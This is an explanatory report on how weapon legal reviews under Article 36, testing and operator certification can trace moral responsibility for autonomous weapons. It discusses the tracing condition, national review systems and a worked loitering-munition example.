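# Weapon reviews, testing and operator certification as ways to trace responsibility for autonomous weapons

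## What does the tracing condition ask for, and why look for it in weapon reviews?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Diplomats, lawyers and philosophers have argued for more than a decade about whether people can still answer for what such a weapon does. Most of the argument has been about rules that states might adopt in future. But in states that buy or build weapons, lawyers already assess whether soldiers could use a new weapon lawfully, engineers and military users test it, and instructors train and examine its operators. If anyone understands an autonomous weapon well enough to answer for it, that person has probably taken part in one of these procedures.

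On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), The Insider's summary of a New York Times investigation, gives the Ukrainian account. Operators sent the drone toward that gas station. On the last stretch of the flight, the drone selected a target by itself, using software that its developers had reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks. It then failed to manoeuvre around a building and blew up nearby.

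Moral responsibility is easy to assign in this case, because somebody picked a gas station. Suppose instead that a unit sends similar drones over a stretch of road where it has good reason to expect only military traffic, and the software mistakes a delivery van for an army truck. The soldiers did not choose the van, and nobody had told them that the software makes this mistake. The programmers did not decide where the drones flew. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed because nobody had the necessary knowledge and control. Such open-ended launches have already happened. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut about two years earlier. According to the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, AI identified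 the targets and the people involved selected only an area.

The term "responsibility gap" goes back to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that machines that learn undermine the knowledge and control that responsibility requires. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller are among the philosophers who are not worried by this. They point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and that societies accept this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) reply in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that the comparison comes close to assuming what is in dispute, because engineers and courts have settled what reasonable care means for bridges, but nobody has yet done so for AI systems. For weapons, reviews and tests are the obvious place to settle it.

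Diplomats usually use the term "meaningful human control" for what would prevent such gaps, meaning the kind of control over a weapon that keeps humans morally responsible for what it does. Having a human "in the loop" does not guarantee it. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, gives the case of a person who can accept or stop a system's recommendation but cannot tell when to intervene, because they lack the information to judge whether the recommendation is correct. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing "control" with "command" in the term, on the grounds that it seems paradoxical to field autonomous systems and then limit them to what human controllers can manage.

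### Where tracing comes from

Later writers on meaningful human control most often build on *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which sets two necessary conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts around it. A weapon fails this condition if it cannot tell civilians from fighters when its users' reasons depend on that difference.

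The tracing condition comes from a theory of ordinary human action. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that people are morally responsible for an action when the decision process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. The second requirement, the ownership condition, excludes people acting under brainwashing or hidden manipulation, who may behave reasonably but serve someone else's reasons. In this theory, a person owns a way of deciding only if she sees that her decisions have effects in the world and that others may react morally to her because of those effects, and holds both views on suitable evidence. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the coin is random, so she has to accept that others will hold her, not the coin, responsible for the outcome.

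Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the process through which people decide and act, so they extend the demand for ownership to the weapon. Their tracing condition keeps the first two of Fischer and Ravizza's three requirements almost unchanged. It leaves out the third, suitable evidence, unless the word "proper" in "proper moral understanding" is meant to cover it. This omission matters for weapons because an official can be sincerely confident in a system because of a manufacturer's presentation.

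The word "tracing" comes from an older idea about blame. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when they crash. We still hold them responsible, because the responsibility traces back to their earlier decision to drink, when they knew they would be driving. If a stranger had secretly drugged the driver's tea, the responsibility would trace back to the stranger.

With autonomous systems, responsibility has to be traced through several people and machines. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a pilot whose aircraft has a collision avoidance system. In a split-second emergency the pilot should normally defer to the system, though he can override it. Before he flies, he is supposed to check whether his equipment will let him do what he ought to do, or have others inspect it for him. If he skips a check he could have made and then cannot override a system that prevents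 him from avoiding a collision, he may be responsible for the crash. He cannot check everything himself, so he relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them has failed in a duty toward him, responsibility may trace to that person instead. Weapon reviewers and testers play roughly the same role for a soldier as the inspectors do for the pilot.

### What the definition requires

A system satisfies the tracing condition when at least one person involved in its design or use meets two requirements. That person "understands or is in the position to understand" what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also realise, or be in the position to realise, that others could justifiably respond to them morally, for instance with blame, given those effects and their own role.

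The words "in the position to" matter because they cover people who could have understood the weapon but did not. A commander who had a week to read a clear test report and left it unopened was in the position to understand the weapon, so his ignorance does not excuse him. A commander to whom nobody sent the report was not in that position. Later restatements tend to lose this distinction. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) calls the 2018 account standard and then paraphrases tracing as a link to "a human who understood its capabilities". Santoni de Sio himself tightened the wording in 2021, when he and Mecacci wrote of a person who "possesses" sufficient knowledge. The looser 2018 wording works well enough for assigning blame after a disaster, but it does less to prevent one, because a commander can meet it without having read the report's warnings.

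Understanding a weapon includes knowing the limits of one's knowledge about it, and does not require being able to predict each thing it will do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci consider a commander who has enough knowledge and training to realise that a system is unpredictable, but sends it on a mission anyway, where it unlawfully kills civilians. The commander is culpable precisely because he knew it was unpredictable.

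One person has to meet both parts of the condition at the same time. In the 2018 paper's example, programmers are well aware of a weapon's limits but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the morally relevant decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs but overestimate the weapon, having had too little training or experience with it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that no one here satisfies the tracing condition, since no one both sees the danger and feels responsible for preventing it.

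The example does not quite fit the definition. The programmers are surely in a position to understand that people might blame them, even though this has not occurred to them. If being in that position were enough, they would pass both parts and there would be no gap. The verdict that there is a gap makes sense only if the second part requires actual awareness, and the passage introducing the example does use the phrase "being aware" for someone who knows that others will attribute the machine's behaviour to them. The best reading seems to be that an opportunity to understand can satisfy the first part, while the second requires a person to know that the weapon's conduct will be attributed to them.

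*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on teams of humans and drone swarms in crisis management, relaxes the demand for a single person by letting tracing lead to "a responsible human or institution". This fits how large organisations work. But in the example above, a defence ministry would then meet the condition because it employs both the programmers and the commanders, even though no individual in it would think any differently.

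Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see tracing as partly preventive. It should ensure that there are people along the chain who are able and motivated to stop bad outcomes before they occur. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and describes the task as building systems with a morally acceptable level of risk, rather than finding someone to blame. But meaningful human control does not make a weapon's use right. A commander who uses a weapon because he knows it cannot comply with the laws of war has it under meaningful human control in the 2018 sense, yet the attack is a crime and the commander is clearly responsible for it.

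### Why the procedures matter

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that satisfying the tracing condition depends partly on the design of institutions, as well as the design of the machine and the environment in which it works. For automated cars, they call for new systems to train and license users. They also call for education about the risks and responsibilities of designing and operating autonomous systems in general. A legal duty alone is not enough, because commanders who have never trained with a weapon may not feel that its actions are theirs, however strict the duty.

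They also question the scholar M. Roorda's defence of NATO targeting procedures, doubting that commanders today could meet the condition just by following the rules. As evidence they cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, of what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. The general must compare its range, accuracy and explosive power with those of human-operated weapons, judge whether it can comply with the law in that particular battlespace, and decide whether the mission calls for closer human supervision. The general must also consider whether staff could deactivate the weapon at once, whether an enemy could tamper with its software or take it over, and how well trained its operators are. A general can't find out how robust the software is just by thinking about it at headquarters, so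 somebody else must have investigated and passed on the answer.

States spread that investigation over a weapon's life:

- From the first study of a new weapon to its adoption, a weapon review is the state's legal assessment of whether it could use the weapon lawfully, which Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires of the parties.
- Test and evaluation consists of trials, and the analysis of their results, that establish what the system does and where it fails, first for the builder's benefit during development and later in realistic conditions with ordinary users.
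- Verification is the check that the builders have made the system to its specification.
- Validation is the check that a system which meets its specification also does what its users need in its real setting.
- Shortly before use, operator certification is a formal finding that a person has completed training, has passed an examination and may operate a given system.

New international rules are unlikely to replace these procedures soon. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a United Nations conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules.

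Whether the procedures create responsibility depends on what "responsibility" means. Moral responsibility in its most serious form is culpability, meaning that a person deserves blame for a wrong because of what they intended, knew or controlled. Legal liability is what a court may impose. Some kinds, such as strict liability, require little more than a causal link between a party and the harm, while criminal liability usually requires knowledge and intention. A government might therefore owe compensation to the family of the van driver in the earlier example even if no individual deserves blame. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out, deciding who pays does not settle who is responsible or how to prevent the next case.

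Accountability, in the narrow sense, is the duty to explain oneself. Private individuals are accountable when they must give their reasons to others who ask. Officials must justify their conduct to a forum that can question them, pass judgement and impose consequences, a definition Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take from the political scientist Mark Bovens. A reviewer who explains to a parliamentary committee why she approved a weapon is accountable for the approval even if she did nothing wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add active responsibility, the forward-looking duty to prevent harm. They give the example of soldiers who know they must use a new AI weapon lawfully but fail to because of poor technical training or pressure from superiors. They argue that tracing helps with all of these forms of responsibility. It supports public accountability by requiring that officials, and not just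 their contractors and technicians, can understand the system and accept a duty to answer for it.

### Five checks

To find out how far a given procedure satisfies the tracing condition, one can put five questions to it.

1. Who understands the weapon's capabilities, limits and likely effects?
2. Do those people know that they answer for what it does?
3. Does a record set down what they understand?
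4. Does that understanding reach the people who use the weapon?
5. Does it describe the version in use?

The first two restate the two parts of the 2018 definition, with the second in the stricter form that the programmers' case requires. This report adds the other three, and a weapon could fail all three and still satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's original definition.

One reason to require a record is that understanding is a state of mind, which nobody else can inspect. The 2018 paper requires a system to respond to human reasons "demonstrably and verifiably", but does not apply those words to tracing. The third check does so by calling for documented understanding, meaning knowledge that a named person holds and that others can check through a record. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that the interval between the decision to authorise an autonomous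 attack and the attack itself lets a commander disclaim knowledge of what the system went on to do. A dated record of what the commander had learned beforehand makes that disclaimer harder to sustain. The record need not be public for this purpose, but outsiders cannot judge what a secret review contains. According to the same paper, no state has publicly disclosed an Article 36 review of an AI-driven cyber tool.

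The fourth check departs furthest from the definition, which a single conscientious designer could satisfy even if no soldier in the field had the relevant knowledge. But that designer will not be present when a unit decides whether to launch, and anyone expected to prevent harm at that point must have the knowledge already. The pilot example suggests the same, since users have a duty to check their systems and designers have a duty not to make the checking impossible or unduly difficult. Without the fourth check, a procedure might also leave the operator in what *Crisis Governance at the Joints* calls a moral crumple zone, where the human nearest the machine takes the blame for failures that arose elsewhere.

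The last check partly restores Fischer and Ravizza's requirement of suitable evidence. Engineers alter software after trials, and a system that learns can alter its own behaviour. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention vehicles whose performance may change from one second to the next in response to new data. An operator can therefore hold a signed test report that was accurate when it was written but no longer describes the weapon. An operator who trusts such a report may be worse off than one with no report, who at least has reason to be careful.

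## What must a state find out and write down under Article 36?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether the Protocol, or any other rule of international law that applies to that state, would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". The drafters did not define the main terms, and states and scholars have since disagreed considerably over them, as Buchan (2026) describes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*.

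Article 36 places the duty on the state and does not require any particular official to understand the weapon or sign for it. Whether a review provides the kind of person the tracing condition requires therefore depends on how each defence ministry organises the work.

### What the words cover

The words "study, development, acquisition or adoption" cover everything from early research to entry into service. Buchan includes research that a state pays a company or university to do, although he thinks a review at that stage can be fairly light. Article 36 does not bind companies, so if a manufacturer develops a weapon for the open market, the duty arises only once a state examines the product, for example to decide on an export licence. A state that buys a weapon also has to review it. It can't rely on the seller's assurances or another government's review, partly because it may plan to use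 the weapon in a way that neither considered.

*A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006), which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published to help governments set up reviews, interprets "new" as new to the state concerned. An army that buys forty-year-old howitzers for the first time therefore has to review them. A state that joins a treaty must also look again at any existing weapon whose legality the treaty may affect.

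It is harder to say when a modified weapon needs a new review. Lawand calls for one whenever a weapon is modified after passing a review, while Buchan would require one only if the change is material. He sees no need for a new review if engineers make a drone lighter to save fuel, but he would require one if they altered software that passively defends a state's own networks so that it pursued intruders into theirs. Buchan's narrower reading saves a lot of work, but somebody has to decide which changes are material, and that person may well be an engineer or a project manager rather than a lawyer.

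A "weapon" is roughly anything that can carry out an attack, including the parts that make the attack possible. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for instance, hold that the review of a missile should include its targeting sensor. "Means" of warfare are other equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack. A surveillance system qualifies if the information it collects is used in targeting, but software that only maps terrain does not. "Methods" are established ways of fighting, such as high-altitude bombing, rather than the tactics a unit chooses in a particular situation. States have paid much less attention to methods than to weapons. The Dutch review commission had examined only one method by the time of the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a comparison of nine countries by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

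Because Article 36 covers weapons whose use would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances," reviewers usually have to say when a weapon's use is lawful, as well as whether it ever is. Some weapons, such as poison, are always unlawful, but most are like the rifle, which is lawful to use against enemy troops and unlawful to use against civilians.

Article 36 requires a state to "determine" whether a weapon is legal, so the state must reach an answer, not merely discuss the question. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, this duty implies that states must set up internal procedures, and other parties may ask to be told about them. Lawand infers that each state needs a standing mechanism. Buchan would also accept a temporary committee, a single official or even a battlefield commander with a legal adviser, if they have the necessary legal expertise, but he doubts that people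 in the field could review complex technology.

### Why reviewers look only at normal use

The 1987 commentary limits the inquiry to a weapon's "normal or expected use". States need not analyse every possible misuse, because "almost any weapon can be misused in a way that would be prohibited". A review that had to cover every misuse could never be finished, and would rule out even ordinary weapons such as rifles.

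This limit is sensible, but it makes the review depend on how military doctrine, rules of engagement and operating procedures describe normal use, and the armed forces write these themselves. An army might tell its lawyers that it will fire a new rocket only at airfields in open country, then run short of ammunition two years later and fire it at a barracks in a town. The original legal opinion may be sound, but it would not cover that attack.

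A weapon can also fail during normal use, as when a faulty fuze makes a shell land 300 metres from its target. The commentary's reason for ignoring misuse does not apply to such failures, and Lawand accordingly includes failure rates among the facts that reviewers should examine. Some national systems, however, leave reliability mostly to people other than the reviewers.

### A review from start to finish

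Lawand's 2006 guide is still the usual reference for how to conduct a review. In 2019 The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* reported that an update was coming, but Buchan still used the 2006 version in 2026.

A review normally starts when the people developing or buying a weapon submit it. In Belgium, the head of the programme must notify the defence ministry's senior legal official as soon as possible, and that official passes the case to a review commission unless the item turns out not to be a weapon, means or method of warfare. But the lawyers may not hear about a weapon that nobody submits. Lawand suggests letting reviewers open a case themselves, as Norway's committee can.

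The reviewers then need a file, which Lawand says should begin with a full technical description of the weapon, its intended targets, and how it injures or destroys. The file should also record how accurate and reliable the targeting mechanism is, how large an area the weapon affects, and whether its effects stay limited in space and time. Medical evidence should cover the expected size of wounds, the likely death rate and, for unfamiliar kinds of injury, whether doctors could recognise and treat them in field conditions. Environmental evidence should cover the type of damage, how long it would last and whether it could be reversed. Reviewers should be able to demand more information and order tests.

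In Belgium, specialists at the Royal Military Academy fired non-lethal projectiles at stand-ins for the human body and built numerical models of the impact. The review commission used these studies in its opinion to suggest lawful ways of using the weapons and to recommend guidelines for users, notably on safe distances.

Once the file is complete, the lawyers check whether any specific rule bans the weapon. Treaties forbid biological and chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines, blinding lasers and weapons that injure mainly by fragments that X-rays can't detect, among others. Some bans are also part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Reviewers apply only the rules that bind their own state, so one country may have to reject an anti-personnel mine that another can lawfully buy.

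If no specific ban applies, the lawyers turn to the general rules. One forbids weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering to anyone, including enemy soldiers. To apply it, the lawyers weigh the expected injuries against the weapon's military purpose, but states disagree about how to do this. Another forbids indiscriminate weapons, meaning those that soldiers cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. A third covers widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment.

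Lawand would also let a reviewer reject a weapon that no existing rule covers on the basis of the Martens clause alone. This clause, which has appeared in treaties since 1899, says that people remain under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. Buchan thinks state practice does not support her view, and treats the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules.

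Several of the most important rules depend on circumstances that a reviewer cannot know. Proportionality, for example, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and only someone considering a particular target can make that comparison. A reviewer can still ask whether the weapon will make the rule hard to follow. Lawand's example is a weapon with a very wide destructive radius, which soldiers would struggle to use lawfully against a target among civilians. She proposes that the reviewer attach conditions to the approval and that the armed forces copy them into the rules of engagement or operating procedures.

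The review produces an opinion that approves the weapon, approves it with conditions, asks for design changes or rejects it. Conditions are common. Dutch officials told Boulanin and Verbruggen that only very few weapons or types of ammunition had received unconditional approval. The state then has to decide whether to go ahead. Lawand says that acquiring a weapon without a favourable opinion is difficult to justify, and that a finding of illegality should legally stop the purchase. Some governments have not given their reviewers the power to stop a purchase.

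### Four national systems

Boulanin and Verbruggen based their comparison on government answers to a questionnaire, so it cannot show how carefully anyone follows the review systems that officials described. The comparison leaves out Australia, so for Australia the table combines a 2005 instruction, as summarised by Lawand, with an internal rule that the Australian Department of Defence later released under freedom of information law.

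| | Who reviews | When | Engineers and doctors | Force of the opinion | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Military lawyers from the army, navy and air force | Depends on the case; may last as long as development | The lawyers consult both | Formal legal advice | Signed written advice, which a second lawyer checks |
| Australia | Head of the defence force's legal service | Lawyers take part at formal decision points; review before entry into service | Health and technology agencies must supply advice | No new weapon may enter service without a review | Register with a copy of every review |
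| Sweden | Independent delegation that the government appoints | On request, preferably early | Both sit on the delegation | Advisory, with a right of appeal to the government | Decisions, which the public may request unless classified |
| Netherlands | Working group, then a commission of senior officials, then the defence minister | On request from the service that wants the weapon | Equipment and medical officials sit on both bodies | The minister's decision binds the armed forces | The commission's secretary keeps reviews and opinions |

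Reviewers in all four countries can draw on technical and medical advice, but the advisers' degree of responsibility for the result differs. Under the British procedure, the experts whom the lawyers consulted must confirm that the information in the opinion is correct before the lawyers sign it. This helps to trace responsibility, because a lawyer who writes that a warhead's fragments travel no more than 200 metres may not be able to tell whether that is true, and the confirmation links the claim to an expert who can.

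Sweden's delegation is more independent because it is not part of the government, but it works from documents supplied by the requesting authority. That authority must also ensure that the relevant tests have been done. The delegation may ask for more if the results fall short of scientific standards or are hard to interpret. In 2017 it was handling about two or three reviews a year.

Dutch legal reviewers do not usually consider how reliable a weapon is, because officials already treat reliability as a critical factor when they choose what to buy. The reviewers can consider it if they have the data. This may be efficient, but the official who approves a weapon as lawful may not know how often it misses, and a weapon that often misses can harm civilians as surely as one that nobody can aim. In Germany, reviewers should normally receive a statement on the weapon's reliability and, where applicable,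 a description of the risks that remain when soldiers use it as intended.

A review opinion can influence decisions without being binding. Belgian opinions are advisory, but the military usually follows them, and Norway's carry significant weight even though a minister or the chief of defence may set them aside. An advisory opinion can even help trace responsibility, because a minister who reads a written warning and buys the weapon anyway has made a decision for which he or she can be held responsible. If the Belgian commission is divided, it must also set out the differing views, so the chief of defence learns that the experts disagreed.

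The Netherlands and Australia deal with change over time in different ways. A Dutch opinion can require another review after a set period, and the Dutch commission extensively modified one of its old opinions in 2015. Australia's internal rule requires a review when a weapon is "materially modified". Australia has also rewritten its general guide. According to the *AWS Legal Review Series* from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the West Point military academy, the latest version includes a part that takes legal officers through the traditional steps of a review.

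### Who reviews, and who has to

Most parties to the Protocol do not seem to review their weapons. Boulanin (2015), in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, put the number known to have a review procedure at 12 to 15 out of 174. Buchan gives "fewer than 20", but he takes this figure from the 2019 article in The Strategist, so the most recent count is about seven years old. That count covers only states whose procedures are known to outsiders, and others may review weapons without disclosing it. Even if the true number were twice as high, more than three-quarters of the parties would have no procedure.

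Boulanin suggests several reasons why some states don't review weapons. Some governments may not know about the duty, and others lack money, lawyers or engineers. Some have no arms industry and trust the states that sell them weapons to have checked that the weapons are lawful. Relying on the seller is understandable for a small country with a few hundred imported missiles, but Article 36 requires the buyer to make its own determination.

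States outside the Protocol, including the United States and Israel, have no treaty duty under Article 36. They would still have a duty if the rule had become customary law, which happens when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Both countries review weapons. The United States began in 1974, three years before the Protocol existed, but regards this as policy and has stated that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel has praised legal reviews as the best way for a state to ensure it uses only lawful means of warfare, without calling them a legal duty.

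One argument that the duty is customary law rests on how many states have joined the treaty. When almost every state has joined, few remain outside whose behaviour could show that the rule binds them anyway. International courts have sometimes dealt with this by treating very wide membership as evidence of custom in itself. Buchan adds that a duty of review appeared as early as the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. In the text that Lawand reprints, however, the signatories only reserved the right to come to an understanding later, whenever somebody made a precise proposal about future improvements in weapons.

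Buchan himself sees two obstacles to the argument from membership. Few parties comply with Article 36, and the non-parties that review weapons avoid saying that the law requires it. These obstacles seem decisive to me, at least for now, because a practice that most parties neglect is poor evidence of what all states believe the law to be.

The ICRC also derives a duty to review weapons from the Geneva Conventions, which require states to respect the laws of war and ensure that others respect them. A state can hardly do this if it gives its soldiers weapons without checking whether it is legal to use them. Buchan accepts the argument but points out that this duty is narrower than Article 36. It covers only the laws of war, and it requires a review only before the weapon reaches the battlefield, so a state bound by this duty alone could spend ten years developing a weapon before a lawyer looked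 at it.

### What states may keep to themselves

Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews or record them in a particular form, and it creates no outside body to check them. During negotiations on the Protocol, some delegates proposed an international committee to assess weapons, but the final treaty has none. Lawand concludes that parties must tell one another about their review procedures but need not share the findings.

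She recommends keeping an archive of opinions so that reviewers stay consistent and have a starting point when they review a modified weapon. This is advice rather than a legal requirement. New Zealand's defence force told Boulanin and Verbruggen in 2017 that it had kept an internal record of its reviews only within the past decade, and nothing in Article 36 suggests that its earlier, unrecorded reviews were invalid.

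Governments justify secrecy mainly on the grounds that opinions contain military information, such as how a weapon performs and how the armed forces mean to use it, and the manufacturer's commercial information. These are good reasons to withhold a missile's range or the design of its seeker, but much less convincing reasons to hide that a review took place, when it was finished and which office signed it. Buchan regards the security concerns as legitimate, but observes that secrecy leads people to doubt whether states review weapons rigorously, or at all.

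Some states give the public partial access to their reviews. Swedes can request the delegation's decisions and any documents that are not classified. New Zealanders may be able to obtain information under a general official information law. Belgium does not classify its reviews but shows them only to people who need to know. US practice is unclear. Lawand, relying on a 2001 presentation by the American military lawyer W. Hays Parks, reports that most US reviews were unclassified and available on request, but Boulanin and Verbruggen were told that the records are classified. Perhaps the practice changed in between.

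Governments have been more willing to describe their review procedures than to release the resulting opinions. Six had briefly outlined their systems during the international talks on autonomous weapons by the time of a briefing from Article 36 (2016), a campaign group named after the provision. The United Kingdom published an account of its reviews in the same year, and France has proposed that states exchange information and agree on best practices. The Australian rule in the table comes from a page that officials released after removing other passages as irrelevant to the request. Outsiders can learn from the rule when a review must happen, but not what any reviewer knew about a particular weapon.

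### The five checks on an ordinary weapon

Suppose an army wants to buy a new mortar round from a foreign company. The round is heavier than the old one and spreads fragments over a wider area. The reviewers read the manufacturer's data, consult an engineer and a doctor, and find no rule that specifically bans it. They approve the round on condition that units do not fire it at targets close to civilians unless a commander has judged that the military advantage outweighs the risk.

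The engineer knows how the round's fuze fails, the doctor knows what the fragments do to a body, and the lawyer knows enough of both to apply the law. Perhaps none of them understands the whole weapon as well as an experienced mortar officer who has fired similar rounds for years. The round passes the first check quite easily, but mainly because mortars are familiar. The review adds that the new round affects a wider area, which the officer could not have guessed from the old ammunition.

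The same familiarity helps with the second check. An officer who orders mortar fire on a village knows, without a reviewer explaining it, that people will blame them for the deaths. The reviewers' own responsibility is less clear. They are responsible for the quality of their opinion, but they approve the round for normal use, not for a particular attack. A lawyer who later reads that the round killed a family may reasonably feel that someone else made the decision.

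A record will exist if the army's state has a system like the four in the table. The record passes the third check if it shows both who supplied the technical facts and who reached the legal conclusion. If it contained only a statement that the round is lawful, an investigator could not tell what anyone had understood about the fragments.

The opinion probably stays in a ministry archive, and the mortar crew sees only the condition, as a line in the operating instructions. That is almost enough for the fourth check. The crew can follow the rule sensibly without having read the medical evidence, as long as it knows how far the fragments fly. If the instructions leave out that distance, the crew won't know enough to carry out the rule.

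The last check is the easiest for a mortar round. Ammunition may age in a depot, but it does not acquire new behaviour, and rounds from the same production run are much alike, so the opinion still applies to the rounds in use until the design changes. If the manufacturer changes the fuze, somebody has to tell the reviewers so that they can compare the new version with the one on file.

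## What changes when the weapon selects its own targets?

When a mortar is fired, the crew and their commander decide whether a target is military, whether the harm to civilians would be excessive and whether to hold fire, so a weapons reviewer can leave those decisions to them. With an autonomous weapon, software makes some of these decisions after launch and out of the commander's sight, so somebody has to find out beforehand how well it makes them and in which settings.

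Governments disagree about whether that person is the reviewer. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, describe two positions. The United States, among others, holds that the rules on conducting attacks do not necessarily determine whether a weapon is lawful, because soldiers can use most weapons lawfully or unlawfully and obeying the rules is the user's job. The Netherlands, among others, wants reviewers to refuse or restrict a weapon unless they are satisfied that the state can use it within those rules. Boulanin and colleagues favour the second position for autonomous weapons, because engineers build part of the legal assessment into the weapon long before anyone launches it. A commander cannot correct a bad target list in the minutes before an attack.

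Reviewers who accept this wider task can ask either whether the weapon itself can comply with the law or whether a person can comply with the law while using it in a particular place. The second question seems better. It could lead a reviewer to approve mediocre recognition software for use against warships far from any shipping lane, and to reject much better software for use in a city. It also keeps a person at the end of the chain, as the tracing condition requires.

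### One munition and three rules

Suppose an army wants to buy a loitering munition, a small aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds something to attack. The operator marks a square on a map, five kilometres on each side, and launches the munition. For up to forty minutes, the software compares the camera's images with stored patterns of military vehicles, and the munition dives at the first match above a set score. The operator can call off the dive by radio.

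The principle of distinction requires attackers to attack only military targets. *New capabilities in warfare* (Backstrom and Henderson, 2012), by an engineer and an Australian air force lawyer, suggests making this easier by limiting the weapon to fewer kinds of target than the law permits. The army could restrict it to things that are military by nature, such as mobile air-defence systems and rocket launchers. An ambulance becomes a lawful target only because of how people use it, and it is very hard to program a weapon to recognise such use. The reviewer would therefore start with the list of targets.

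In an example from Backstrom and Henderson, experience has shown that a 90 per cent match reliably indicates an enemy target, but the object in view scores 81. A munition with a high threshold for attack will miss real launchers, but lowering the threshold means it will hit more civilian vehicles. A programmer has to set the threshold as a number, and the law does not supply one. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia spoke of "reasonable belief", and at least two states' rules of engagement require "reasonable certainty".

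If the army sets the match threshold at 95 per cent and the sensors' error is one percentage point either way, a vehicle must score at least 96. If dust or rain widens the error to ten points, even a perfect match falls short, and the reviewer would have to forbid launches in such weather. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many mistaken attacks the army will risk to destroy more launchers, so the choice should not be left to a programmer's default setting.

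The enemy will also try to cause mistakes. Buchan mentions that someone could alter a school bus so that the software takes it for a military transport. A good score on ordinary photographs doesn't show whether the software can resist this kind of deception, so the reviewer needs to know whether the testers tried it.

Suppose the munition correctly finds a rocket launcher with a family car parked beside it. Whether the attack is lawful then depends on proportionality. In 2012 Backstrom and Henderson knew of no weapon with sensors or software designed to detect civilians near a target, and a munition without them could identify the launcher perfectly and still kill the family.

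Image recognition has improved greatly since then, but counting the people in the car is only part of the assessment. The value of destroying one launcher also depends on the commander's plans for that day. Backstrom and Henderson cite William Boothby's 2009 book *Weapons and the Law of Armed Conflict* for the view that the technology of the time could not be programmed to make this judgement, and that armies should therefore use such weapons where they expect little harm to civilians. They also imagine a system that learns proportionality from its instructors and, like a junior officer, is given more freedom if it does well in exercises.

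Unless such a system exists, the commander has to judge proportionality before launch, for every launcher the munition might find in twenty-five square kilometres over forty minutes. This is feasible in an empty desert but probably not over a suburb in the afternoon, because nobody can know where cars will be parked. The commander must still make the judgement, but the reviewer can make it feasible by limiting the area and the flight time. To set those limits, the reviewer needs to know the warhead's lethal radius and how much civilian traffic varies.

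The third rule, on precautions, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Some states and experts infer that a person must supervise an autonomous weapon and be able to veto its attacks. Others reply that this reading could outlaw missiles that nobody can recall after launch, and that automated air defences may take better precautions than people when there are only seconds to act.

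Our munition has a radio link, so the reviewer should find out how easily an enemy can jam it, what the munition does when the link fails, and how many seconds the operator has before impact. Even a perfect link helps only if the operator does something useful, such as looking for civilians, rather than just confirming the symbol on the screen. Backstrom and Henderson suggest that the software should recommend an attack only when the area is clear of non-military objects. If the area isn't clear, the software could show how to hit the target without recommending an attack.

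The reviewer might approve the weapon for use against listed types of launcher, in open country, in clear weather and with a working link. Buchan reaches a similar result for an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun. In his example, the vehicle distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer gives commanders a checklist of the conditions that matter. Buchan cites a 2023 article by Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders for this approach. Each item depends on a test that somebody else carried out.

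### What the lawyer needs from the engineers

Backstrom and Henderson explain that a lawyer can review a sword by looking at it, but the lawfulness of a weapon that can choose when to fire may depend on design, manufacturing and test methods that a lawyer can't inspect by eye.

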